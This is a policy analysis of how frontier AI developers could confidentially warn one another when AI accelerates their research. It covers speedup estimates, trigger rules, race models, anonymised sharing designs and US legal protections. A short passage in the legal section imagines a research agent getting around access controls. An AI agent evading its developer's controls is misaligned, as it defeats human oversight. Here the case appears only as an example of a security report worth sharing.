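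The threshold therefore concerns the pace of progress in the company's models. It does not measure each researcher's productivity, how much code AI writes or whether AI can do research alone. Expected progress counts as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could cross the threshold based on a forecast.

METR's factor of 1.9 only approximates the number the policy requires. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If AI was already speeding up research by the end of METR's baseline period, the baseline rate is too high and the true factor is larger than 1.9. The factor is smaller if progress was faster during an earlier stretch. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities.

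Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in its early November S-1, the filing an American company makes before it first sells shares to the public. Investors and competitors received something like an acceleration warning at the same time, in a document written for investors.

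### A trigger at a factor of 2

Suppose the Forum's members have agreed to warn one another when the speedup factor reaches 2, and METR gives one member an estimate of 1.9 for its own models, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. There are three possible rules for deciding whether that company should warn the others.

| Rule | Applied to this result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Warn if the central estimate reaches 2 | 1.9 is below 2 | No warning |
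| Warn if the upper bound reaches 2 | 2.8 is above 2 | Warning |
| Warn if the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is at least 25 percent | The chance is roughly 40 to 55 percent | Warning |

The chance in the last row depends on an assumption, because an estimate and an interval do not determine how likely each value in the interval is. One approach treats 1.9 as the midpoint, with an even chance on either side, and assumes that the values above it tail off along a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 40 percent. Another approach fits one bell curve to the two ends of the interval, which moves the midpoint to about 2.05 and gives about 56 percent. Both figures are close to even odds, so they give a company little basis for choosing between "reached" and "not reached." They are also approximations, because a 95 percent confidence interval describes how reliable a method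 is over many uses.

The differences between the rules are clearer over many estimates. The next table shows how often each rule would trigger a warning if the company's measurements were about as uncertain as METR's, with 95 percent of its estimates falling within a factor of 1.37 of the true speedup. With that uncertainty, the central rule would trigger a warning once the estimate reached 2, the probability rule at about 1.8 and the upper-bound rule at about 1.46.

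| True speedup factor | Central estimate | Upper bound | 25 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (a warning is a false alarm) | 4% | 56% | 13% |
| 1.8 (a warning is a false alarm) | 26% | 90% | 51% |
| 2.2 (silence is a missed warning) | 72% | 99% | 90% |
| 2.5 (silence is a missed warning) | 92% | Over 99% | 98% |

The central rule is the simplest to follow and raises few false alarms. But when research is really going 2.2 times as fast, it misses more than a quarter of the warnings it should produce. It also gives a developer an incentive to choose an analysis whose result falls just under the threshold. METR's alternative analyses gave speedup factors from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that wanted to stay silent could probably find a respectable reason to.

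The upper-bound rule almost never misses a real doubling, but it triggers a warning more than half the time when the true factor is only 1.5. A company with an estimate of 1.2 and an interval of 0.7 to 2.1 would have to send a warning only because its data were poor. If developers sent many warnings like that, other developers would soon stop reading them carefully. Automated Indicator Sharing lost much of its value because users could not pick out the reports that mattered to them.

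The probability rule makes better use of the evidence, and members can adjust it to the costs they care about. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed warning and p the chance that the factor exceeds 2. Warning is the better choice when the expected cost of silence is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Members should send a warning when p > F / (F + M), where p is the probability that the speedup is real, F is the harm from a false alarm, and M is the harm from a missed warning. If they think a missed warning is three times as bad as a false alarm, they should warn when p is above 25 percent. If they think it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent. They would do best to agree on the ratio before anyone has a warning to send, when no member knows whether it will be the sender or a recipient.

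This rule is easier to abuse in one respect, because somebody has to estimate the probability, and a company can skew an estimate it dislikes. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with employee-like access inside a developer, could make the estimate instead. The members could also agree in advance on the benchmarks, the baseline and the method of analysis, and require the sender to report any departure from them. The probability rule with an outside assessor is probably the best of these options, but a group without an assessor might prefer the central rule with a lower trigger, such as 1.8. In the table's simplified conditions, that version of the central rule and the probability rule would lead to warnings at almost the same point.

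The trigger's wording matters as much as the rule, because METR's figures would lead to a different answer if the trigger counted only the part of the speedup caused by AI. With 80 percent of the gain due to AI, the AI-caused factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The overall factor would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone accounted for a doubling, and the chance of that is only about 20 to 28 percent. The 80 percent share is METR's guess and one of its least certain figures, so a warning should not depend on it. Anthropic's wording is better because it counts the whole speedup, as long as the company can plausibly attribute it to AI.

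A factor averaged over a year also lags behind the current pace of research. If progress runs at its old pace for six months and at three times that pace for the next six, the average for the year is 2. By the time the average reaches the trigger, research has already been three times as fast for half a year. A shorter period would show the change sooner, but it would include fewer models, so the interval would be wider.

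A second, lower trigger would help with the delay. The members could send an early notice at a speedup of 1.5 and a full warning at 2, much as FS-ISAC raises its threat level in steps. Anthropic's published estimates had passed 1.5 before METR finished its work. Mowshowitz recalls that a system card from about six weeks before his November article put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Rivals could read that card, so they did not need a private notice. They would need one when the change appears only in unreleased models, as the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 did.

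### A template for a warning

A warning needs six entries, which should fit on a page. The example uses METR's estimate for Anthropic as if a developer were sending it to its peers. The example doesn't describe any research method, but how to pass on such a message without helping competitors is a separate problem.

| Entry | What the sender states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What it measured, on which tasks, and whether unreleased models are included | Growth in AECI scores on well-specified tasks, including unreleased models |
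| Baseline | The earlier period, and whether AI was already helping then | March 2024 to October 2025; AI may have helped toward the end |
| Range | The central estimate, the interval and the results of other reasonable analyses | 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8; other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Attribution to AI | AI's share of the gain, the basis for it and the causes ruled out | Perhaps 80 percent, a judgment; faster growth in training compute is not the cause |
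| Confidence | The chance that the factor exceeds the trigger, who estimated it and the main doubts | Roughly 40 to 55 percent for a trigger of 2; an outside evaluator supplied the estimate; models are nearing the top of many benchmarks |
| Date | The period covered, the date of the estimate and the date of the next one | October 2025 to October 2026; estimated at the end of October; next estimate in January |

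A sender that cannot estimate AI's share should write "unknown" and send the warning anyway, because working out the cause may take longer than noticing the speedup. If a later estimate materially changes the warning, the sender should send a correction with the same six entries, so that recipients can see which ones changed.

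## Sharing the warning without helping rivals

An acceleration warning describes the sender's own advantage, whereas a bank's report describes an outside attacker. The sender can leave out its method, or a contract can forbid recipients to copy it, but recipients will still know that a rival is ahead.

A dispute over a mathematical proof in September 2026 suggests that even a rumor of a result can help a competitor. According to OpenAI's account, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the company heard rumors on September 1 that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. "Inspired by these rumors" and by a jump in its internal model's performance, OpenAI set AI agents to work on all the open problems. About 88 hours later, the agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion.

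Whether OpenAI also learned a method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved a related problem. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their approach. OpenAI denies this. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster says that OpenAI already had a team on the problem, and that word of the pair's work led the team to concentrate on a neglected technique called forcing. Even if he is wrong about the technique, OpenAI itself says the rumors helped prompt its effort.

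A speedup factor reveals less than news of a solved problem. Developers already expect AI to accelerate research, and METR has published a speedup factor of about 2 for Anthropic, so a private warning that a developer had reached 2 would now reveal little. But a warning that a developer had reached 4 would reveal that someone had found a much better way of using AI in research, and rivals would start looking for it.

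### How AI developers compare with banks

AI developers meet the conditions for successful sharing less well than banks do. They deal with one another repeatedly, through the Frontier Model Forum and elsewhere, and those that receive a warning could act on it at once by tightening control of their research agents or their defenses against theft. But a developer that expects its lead to become permanent has less reason to care what the others will think of it later.

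The most serious obstacle is that a warning may shorten the sender's lead, which is worth billions of dollars. The group is also so small that a sender would find it hard to stay anonymous.

The developers may face a common accident, though there is no common attacker behind a speedup. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. The signatories include Pachocki and Kaplan, who later published their companies' loss curves. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz,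 2026) reported that on September 12, within a nine-hour span, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace despite years of feuds.

Developers risk little by making such statements. The statements are fair evidence that the developers would accept a slowdown binding on everyone, but much weaker evidence that any of them would disclose a lead.

### What race models predict

Economists and AI researchers have studied whether competitors take more risks when they know one another's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, x, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. When μ is high, capability affects the outcome more than skimping on safety does. The winner's AI works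 safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
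| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Disaster is least likely when no developer knows anyone's position, including its own, but developers that measure their own research already know theirs. An acceleration warning moves them toward knowing everyone's. With two teams, that makes a disaster more likely when skill matters a lot, and less likely when skill matters little and the teams are less hostile.

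Openness is dangerous when the race is close. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, but a weak team can win only when the other is weak too.

In that model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part in a similar race between two states:

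Chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the race's "decisiveness". A leader ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20. Public knowledge leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap, but to cut corners if they discover a narrow one. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above it.

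Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration in a close race, and the Americans launched their own satellite four months later. The researchers chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases show that its effects can happen, but not how often.

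The models apply only partly to acceleration warnings. In them, each competitor's capability is revealed once, whereas a warning reveals a rate of progress among companies that already know roughly where their rivals stand from released AI models. The most useful lesson is that sharing is more dangerous when the race is more decisive. If AI research speedups compound, a small lead soon becomes a large one, which makes the race highly decisive. Sharing would then be most dangerous in the "explosion" scenario, which is also where warnings are most needed.

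Finding a wide gap may not calm competitors either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, the state that is behind waits to catch up before using a risky technology, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version, a larger gap increased the risk when the rivals were highly hostile.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little experimental evidence on this point. In the experiment, 338 people played a repeated game in pairs. In each round, a player advanced 1 step by choosing "Safe" or 1.5 steps by choosing "Unsafe", which added to that player's risk of a setback. Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and those who fell behind also tended to take more risks. The effect of the opponent's choice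 was robust, but the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings were exploratory, and the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players could also see their opponent's choices, which an acceleration warning need not reveal.

### Why secrecy can be worse

Unlike these models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets competitors agree to slow down and check that the others are complying. Two firms can each race or keep pace with safety research, and the risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, so a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival responds by racing too. If safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, a year of undetected racing produces a lead equal to six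 months of racing.

Firms can therefore sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough or the danger large enough. The results below apply Fudenberg and Koh's formula to invented values. In this example, a year of racing adds 0.4 to the logarithm of a firm's own profit and subtracts 0.2 from the logarithm of its rival's, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year.

| Disaster rate per year while capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest delay at which restraint can hold |
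|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | About 1 year |
| 0.15 | About 3 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any delay |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay. The main argument against keeping speedups secret is that rivals cannot trust a slowdown they cannot observe. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals could still race whatever the delay, so openness makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

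Trust matters as well as speed. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that firms cannot restart once they stop, and that each is unsure whether its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, they always race to disaster. When trust is middling, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

Together, the models suggest that warnings are best shared among developers that have already agreed how to respond. A developer that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners if there is no agreement, but under an agreement the same information can reassure it that a rival's slowdown is real.

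### When warning is worthwhile for the sender

A developer still has to choose to send the warning. The condition below is illustrative and does not come from any of the models:

Share if S × B > L × C

S is the chance that the warning leads to a safer response, and B is the benefit of that response to the sender. L is the chance that the warning makes the sender lose its lead, and C is the value of that lead. Both chances include only changes that the warning would cause, so a rival that would have sped up anyway does not count.

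Suppose B is 100 and C is 60, in any common unit. A developer could send its rivals a report under its own name, or it could give the details to a trusted intermediary that tells them only that some member has reached the trigger.

| | Named report | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a safer response (S) | 30% | 25% |
| Expected benefit (S × 100) | 30 | 25 |
| Chance of a lost lead (L) | 70% | 20% |
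| Expected cost (L × 60) | 42 | 12 |
| Better choice for the sender | Stay silent | Warn |

The intermediary makes a safer response slightly less likely, because recipients learn less, but it reduces the sender's expected loss much more. If the lead were worth more than 125, the sender would stay silent even with an intermediary, so the company with the most valuable lead is the hardest to persuade to share a warning.

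*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model. One laboratory finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning that would help defenders reduce the danger. A rival then decides whether to speed up. The warning contains no method or measure of performance, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival infers that the sender may be ahead. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

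In Ding's numerical example, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with such proof publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel to the defenders, which the rival cannot see. The rival now speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and 31 percent of the advanced laboratories report, either publicly or confidentially.

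These figures come from an illustrative model of two laboratories and are not forecasts. In the model, the confidential reports never reach the rival, whereas an ISAC for AI developers would have rivals as members. Ding's result therefore supports giving the full warning to an intermediary, but is a reason for caution about sending it directly to other developers. The problem is worse for an acceleration warning because the danger it reports is the sender's own progress, which a rival would learn without having to infer it.

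Paying developers to warn would not solve this. In Ding's example without the confidential channel, a moderate reward reduces the risk of an accident. A large reward brings more warnings but also makes the rival speed up after every one, and the risk is then higher than if nobody had warned.

### Six ways to pass on the news

Suppose six developers all have a speedup factor of 1.3, measured in the same way. One then rises to 2.5, and the agreed trigger is 2. The center could use any of these designs:

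| Design | What the other five receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named report | "Developer F has reached 2.5." | Rivals know whom to imitate and whose staff to recruit |
| Anonymous report | "A member has reached 2.5." | There are only five candidates |
| Average | "The mean is 1.5." | Recipients can often work out the figure |
| Bands | "Five members are below 1.5 and one is between 2 and 3." | Rivals learn that one company is well ahead |
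| Yes-or-no alarm | "At least one member has reached 2." | Recipients must guess how many, and how far above 2 |
| Secure multiparty computation | Any result the members agreed to calculate | Nobody checks the figures that go in |

In a group this small, a recipient can quickly narrow down who sent an anonymous warning. After ruling itself out, it starts with a 20 percent chance that each of the other five companies is the sender. It may then notice that one of them has bought an unusual number of chips. If the real sender is four times as likely as any other company to have done that, the chance that this company is the sender rises to 50 percent. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 80 percent.

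An average can still reveal a firm's exact figure. When the mean of the six factors rises from 1.3 to 1.5, their total rises by 1.2. Anyone who assumes that only one firm's factor changed can add 1.2 to 1.3 and get 2.5. The assumption could be wrong, since the mean would also be 1.5 if all six had risen by 0.2, but a recipient whose own figure didn't change can rule that out.

Publishing a less precise average doesn't help much. If the center rounds the mean to the nearest half, it publishes 1.5 both before and after the change, so nobody receives a warning. Publishing the median wouldn't reveal the change either, because it stays at 1.3.

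A yes-or-no alarm protects the sender better. A recipient that has not reached 2 itself can't tell which of the 31 possible combinations of the other five set off the alarm, or whether the highest factor is 2.1 or 5. But the alarm won't show when a second developer passes 2, because it will already be on. The developer that set it off learns nothing from it about the others, although it may be the one that most needs to know whether another has passed 2.

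Leaving recipients to guess has its own risk, because they may assume the worst, as American planners did in 1957 when they had an alarming claim and no reliable figures. The center could reduce that risk by adding only the highest band that any member has reached: "At least one member has reached 2, and none has reached 3." This would limit how far recipients could overestimate the speedup, but wouldn't reveal how many developers are involved.

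Secure multiparty computation is a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their own figures. To find a total, each developer splits its factor into six random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the six numbers it holds and announces the subtotal. The subtotals add up to the sum of all the factors. A yes-or-no alarm needs a more complicated calculation based on the same principle.

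The method removes the need for a central store of secrets, but the result can still leak information. A mean of 1.5 reveals just as much whether or not anyone collected the figures in one place. The calculation also cannot show whether a developer chose a fair baseline, so developers would still need outside assessors.

A trusted intermediary that issues the alarm along with the highest band is probably the best design for six developers. If the developers later worry more about theft from the center than about its judgment, assessors could verify each factor inside the company and use secure computation only to combine the factors.

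### Draft rules for one warning

The following draft assumes that an assessor has confirmed the factor of 2.5. It divides the material into four parts, so that few people see anything a rival could use.

| Detail | Recipients | TLP label | Permitted use | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research records and raw test results | Two named assessors, who read them on the developer's premises | RED | Checking the estimate | The center accepts or rejects the estimate |
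| The six-entry warning, with the sender's name | Three named analysts at the center | RED | Deciding whether to issue an alarm, and correcting it later | The center deletes it 12 months after the alarm ends |
| The alarm and the highest band | The chief executive, safety head and security head of each member, by name | RED | The Forum's nine safety purposes, plus delaying a training run or release | The next estimate, or 90 days at most |
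| Recommended precautions, with no figures and no mention of a speedup | Staff at each member who need them | AMBER+STRICT | Carrying out the precautions | The center withdraws them |

The center has to send the alarm and the precautions as separate messages because executives are not allowed to repeat a RED message to their staff. They can pass on the precautions, such as requiring human approval for large experiments, without explaining what prompted them. If a parent company controls a developer's computing budget, the center should also send the alarm to the person there who could approve a delay, naming them as a recipient. The membership contract must authorize the center to base an alarm on RED figures, because otherwise the label would bar it from passing anything on.

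The alarm lapses after 90 days unless the center renews it, but recipients will still remember it, so the ban on competitive use should last longer, perhaps two years. Leaving heads of research off the list of recipients makes copying less likely, but the chief executives who receive the warning also direct research, and they cannot keep what they learned from influencing their decisions.

The center needs a way to notice misuse of warnings. Ding points out that nobody can tell whether a rival sped up in response to a warning without comparing its pace with its earlier schedule. Each member could give the center a sealed quarterly plan for dividing its computing power. If a member moved a large share to automated research soon after an alarm, an assessor could open the plan and ask why.

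The sender could also offer the others something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. A developer that sends an acceleration warning could attach its methods for monitoring research agents, which would make the safer response easier. It would have to choose those methods carefully, because some oversight tools also speed up research.

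### False warnings, silence, leaks and theft

Each way the exchange could fail should leave some trace, though a careful offender might hide it.

| Failure | Sign to look for | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest false alarm | The next estimate falls back below the trigger | The sender issues a correction |
| Strategic warning | The assessor cannot reproduce the estimate, or the sender takes no precautions itself | The center withholds or withdraws the alarm |
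| Silence | A report is missing, or a new model is far better than past reports implied | The center sends in an assessor |
| Leak | Outsiders repeat wording or figures from the alarm | The center traces the copy and suspends the recipient |
| Theft from the center | Someone opens a decoy file, or details that only the center held appear elsewhere | The center tells the affected developers and stops collecting data |

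A developer might send a warning to make its rivals slow down or to impress investors. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reports that economists have found several such motives for disclosing research results, including signaling strength, driving cautious competitors out of the race and creating a public record that prevents others from patenting an idea. The patent motive hardly applies to a confidential alarm, but the other two do. A bluff can also backfire by making rivals speed up, as Khrushchev's did. The center should therefore issue no alarm until an assessor has checked the figure, even if that delays the alarm by a few weeks.

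When only developers with bad news send reports, a withheld warning is the hardest failure to detect. Every member, including those below the trigger, should report on the same day each month so that a missing report stands out. Regular reports also protect the sender, because a message to the center no longer suggests that something has happened. A dishonest member could still falsely report 1.3 every month. Ding recommends comparing voluntary warnings with mandatory evaluation records that an outside body holds in confidence, which would catch a developer whose records contradicted its reports.

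To trace a leak, the center could give each recipient a slightly different wording of the alarm. If a newspaper printed a phrase unique to one copy, the center would know whose copy had leaked, though not who had leaked it. A recipient could avoid being traced by paraphrasing the alarm. If an alarm has spread so widely that rivals outside the group have begun to react, the center should tell all members at once, because confidentiality no longer protects the sender.

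A center that held six developers' warnings in one place would attract foreign intelligence services and criminals. It can limit the damage from a theft by leaving the raw records with the developers and deleting old warnings on schedule. But a thief who took the six-entry warning would still learn which company is furthest ahead, and so which to attack next. The center should alert that company within hours of discovering a theft, without waiting to learn exactly what the thief took.

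## Securing legal protection for the exchange

A membership contract binds the developers that sign it, but it cannot stop a regulator or a customer from suing them over what they share. American banks and utilities rely on federal statutes for that protection. Congress wrote those statutes to address cyberattacks, and they don't cover most of what a warning of AI research speedup would contain.

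### What the 2015 Act protects

The most important statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA despite the shared initials. *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets a company share two kinds of information with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, regardless of other laws. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the internet address an intruder used. A defensive measure is a step that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or weakness, such as a rule that blocks the address. The term excludes steps that seriously harm someone else's system without permission.

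A bank that sends both to its rivals gets four protections:

- The exchange does not violate antitrust law, as long as its aim is to help prevent, investigate or limit a cyber threat.
- Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing that followed the Act's rules. If the bank also tells the federal government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's official process to get this protection.
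- Nobody can obtain the information from an agency through federal, state or local public-records laws.
- Agencies may not use the information to regulate or punish the bank's lawful activities, although it may inform rules about the security of information systems.

In return, the sender must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat, and both sides must secure the information they hold. Recipients must also obey any lawful limits the sender sets on use or further sharing. This gives limited-use agreements some support in statute, which AI developers would also want. The Act creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning, according to the U.S. Code.

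The Act's antitrust protection does not cover fixing prices, dividing up markets, or exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. A developer's forecast of how much sooner its next model will arrive comes uncomfortably close to a plan for future competition.

### An acceleration warning, clause by clause

Suppose a developer tells its rivals, "Our speedup factor passed 2 in October, and AI accounts for most of the gain." The U.S. Code (2017) lists eight kinds of information that count as a cyber threat indicator.

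| Clause | What it covers | Does the warning fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Malicious probing of a system | No. Nobody is probing anything. |
| B | A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a weakness | No, unless the warning explains how an AI agent got around a control |
| C | A security vulnerability, or odd activity that suggests one | No. Fast research is not a flaw in a system. |
| D | A way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in | No |
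| E | Malicious remote control of computers | No |
| F | Actual or potential harm caused by an incident | No. There has been no incident. |
| G | Any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat | Probably not |
| H | Any combination of these | No. It adds nothing if the other clauses fail. |

Clause G gives the developer the best chance of protection because it is broad, but it applies only if there is a cybersecurity threat. The Act defines such a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the system or its information. A developer's research runs on its own computers with its permission, so it probably does not meet this definition.

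A lawyer could answer that faster research will soon produce models that are better at cyberattacks. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the Act's definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI". But he told Roll Call that the Act would "absolutely" benefit from an update covering threats such as distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). If even an attack on a model needs clearer wording, a speedup factor almost certainly does too. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between developers, but still recommends an explicit exemption for AI.

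Some related messages would have a better chance:

- "Someone at this address tried to copy our training code." This is an ordinary cyber threat indicator.
- "A research agent used this method to get around our access controls." This fits clause B.
- "Require human approval before an agent changes its own permissions." This is probably a defensive measure, if it answers a suspected weakness.

If a center sends its alarm and its recommended precautions separately, the Act might therefore protect the precautions but not the alarm. Sharing the alarm would not be illegal for that reason alone, since the Act does not limit otherwise lawful activity, but the developers would have to defend it under ordinary law.

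### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11. Congress passed it in 2015 with a ten-year term and has since let it lapse twice.

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | Temporary renewal |
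| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | Renewed, with retroactive effect from September 30, 2025 |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Extended by a stopgap funding law |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) gives the dates of the lapses, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the retroactive renewal, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) covers the latest extension. Even after the Act expires, it continues to protect information that companies had already shared.

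Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to add a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law to the annual defense bill, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House version of the bill includes a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate homeland security committee, will not support a long renewal without new limits on government contact with social media companies. He will lose the chair in January because Democrats won the Senate in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Roll Call suggested before the election that a Democratic Senate could negotiate a version that accounts for AI.

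Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the year of short renewals, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share. A center for AI developers would be new and would handle an unfamiliar kind of information, so its members' lawyers would probably be more cautious than those at a bank that has shared threat data since 1999.

### Protected critical infrastructure information

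An older statute, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, protects what companies voluntarily tell the Department of Homeland Security about the security of critical infrastructure. A company marks its submission with a statement asking for protection, and if the department accepts the submission, it becomes protected critical infrastructure information (PCII). PCII is exempt from public-records laws, and neither the government nor a private party may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

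The department may still use PCII to warn other companies or the public, provided it protects the source and any proprietary details. This would appeal to AI developers because an agency could receive a full report and share only a warning.

PCII protection is also limited by subject. The information has to concern the security of critical infrastructure, for example an attack on it, its ability to withstand one, or a problem in operating it. An August 2026 report urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as the lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Designation would make it easier to argue that information about protecting models and data centers qualifies, but a speedup factor describes neither an attack nor a defense. The 2002 law also has no antitrust exemption, so it would not help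 developers that warn one another directly.

If neither statute applied, a developer that told an agency about a speedup could still ask the agency to withhold the report under the general public-records exemption for confidential business information. That exemption does not stop the agency from using the report for regulatory purposes.

### CIPAC and its replacement

For almost twenty years, government and industry could legally hold private talks about infrastructure through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings, but the Department of Homeland Security had exempted CIPAC. The FBI, CISA and intelligence agencies used it to coordinate with the owners of water, power, internet and telephone systems, as CyberScoop explained. The Trump administration closed it in March 2025.

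In a Federal Register notice of July 1, 2026, the department announced a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). According to the Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the notice (2026), ANCHOR-CI consists of sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils, which advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through the director of CISA. Smart Cities Dive, citing the filing, reported that its members include infrastructure operators, government officials and organizations directly responsible for security and resilience. In its announcement, reproduced in HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*, CISA promises a wider range of partners than CIPAC had.

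An industry council for frontier developers would be a good place to discuss how a warning system should work, but not to send the warnings. The councils exist to give advice, and the participation of law enforcement and intelligence agencies would discourage developers from reporting uncertain figures early. Council members are also not exempt from antitrust law just because officials attend.

### How antitrust law treats shared information

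Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Courts usually judge a standalone exchange of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that the industry's structure and the nature of the information matter most. Later courts have also asked how old and how specific the information is, and whether the public can see it.

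| Question | Lower risk | Higher risk | An acceleration warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old is the information? | Historical | Current, or about future plans | Current, perhaps with a forecast |
| Whom does it describe? | The industry as a whole | One named company | One company, unless an intermediary conceals the source |
| What is it about? | Technical details of an attack | Prices, output or strategy | The pace of product development |
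| How many competitors are there? | Many | A few | About six |
| Can customers see it too? | Yes | No | No |

Current data about one firm is riskiest in a concentrated market because a competitor can act on it immediately. Suppose a developer is hurrying to release a model in March because it fears a rival will release a better one in April. A confidential report then shows that the rival's research has hardly sped up. The developer can wait until September and go on charging for its older model. Customers get the new model six months later, even though the firms made no agreement. The developer could not have safely delayed the release based on last year's figures or an industry average.

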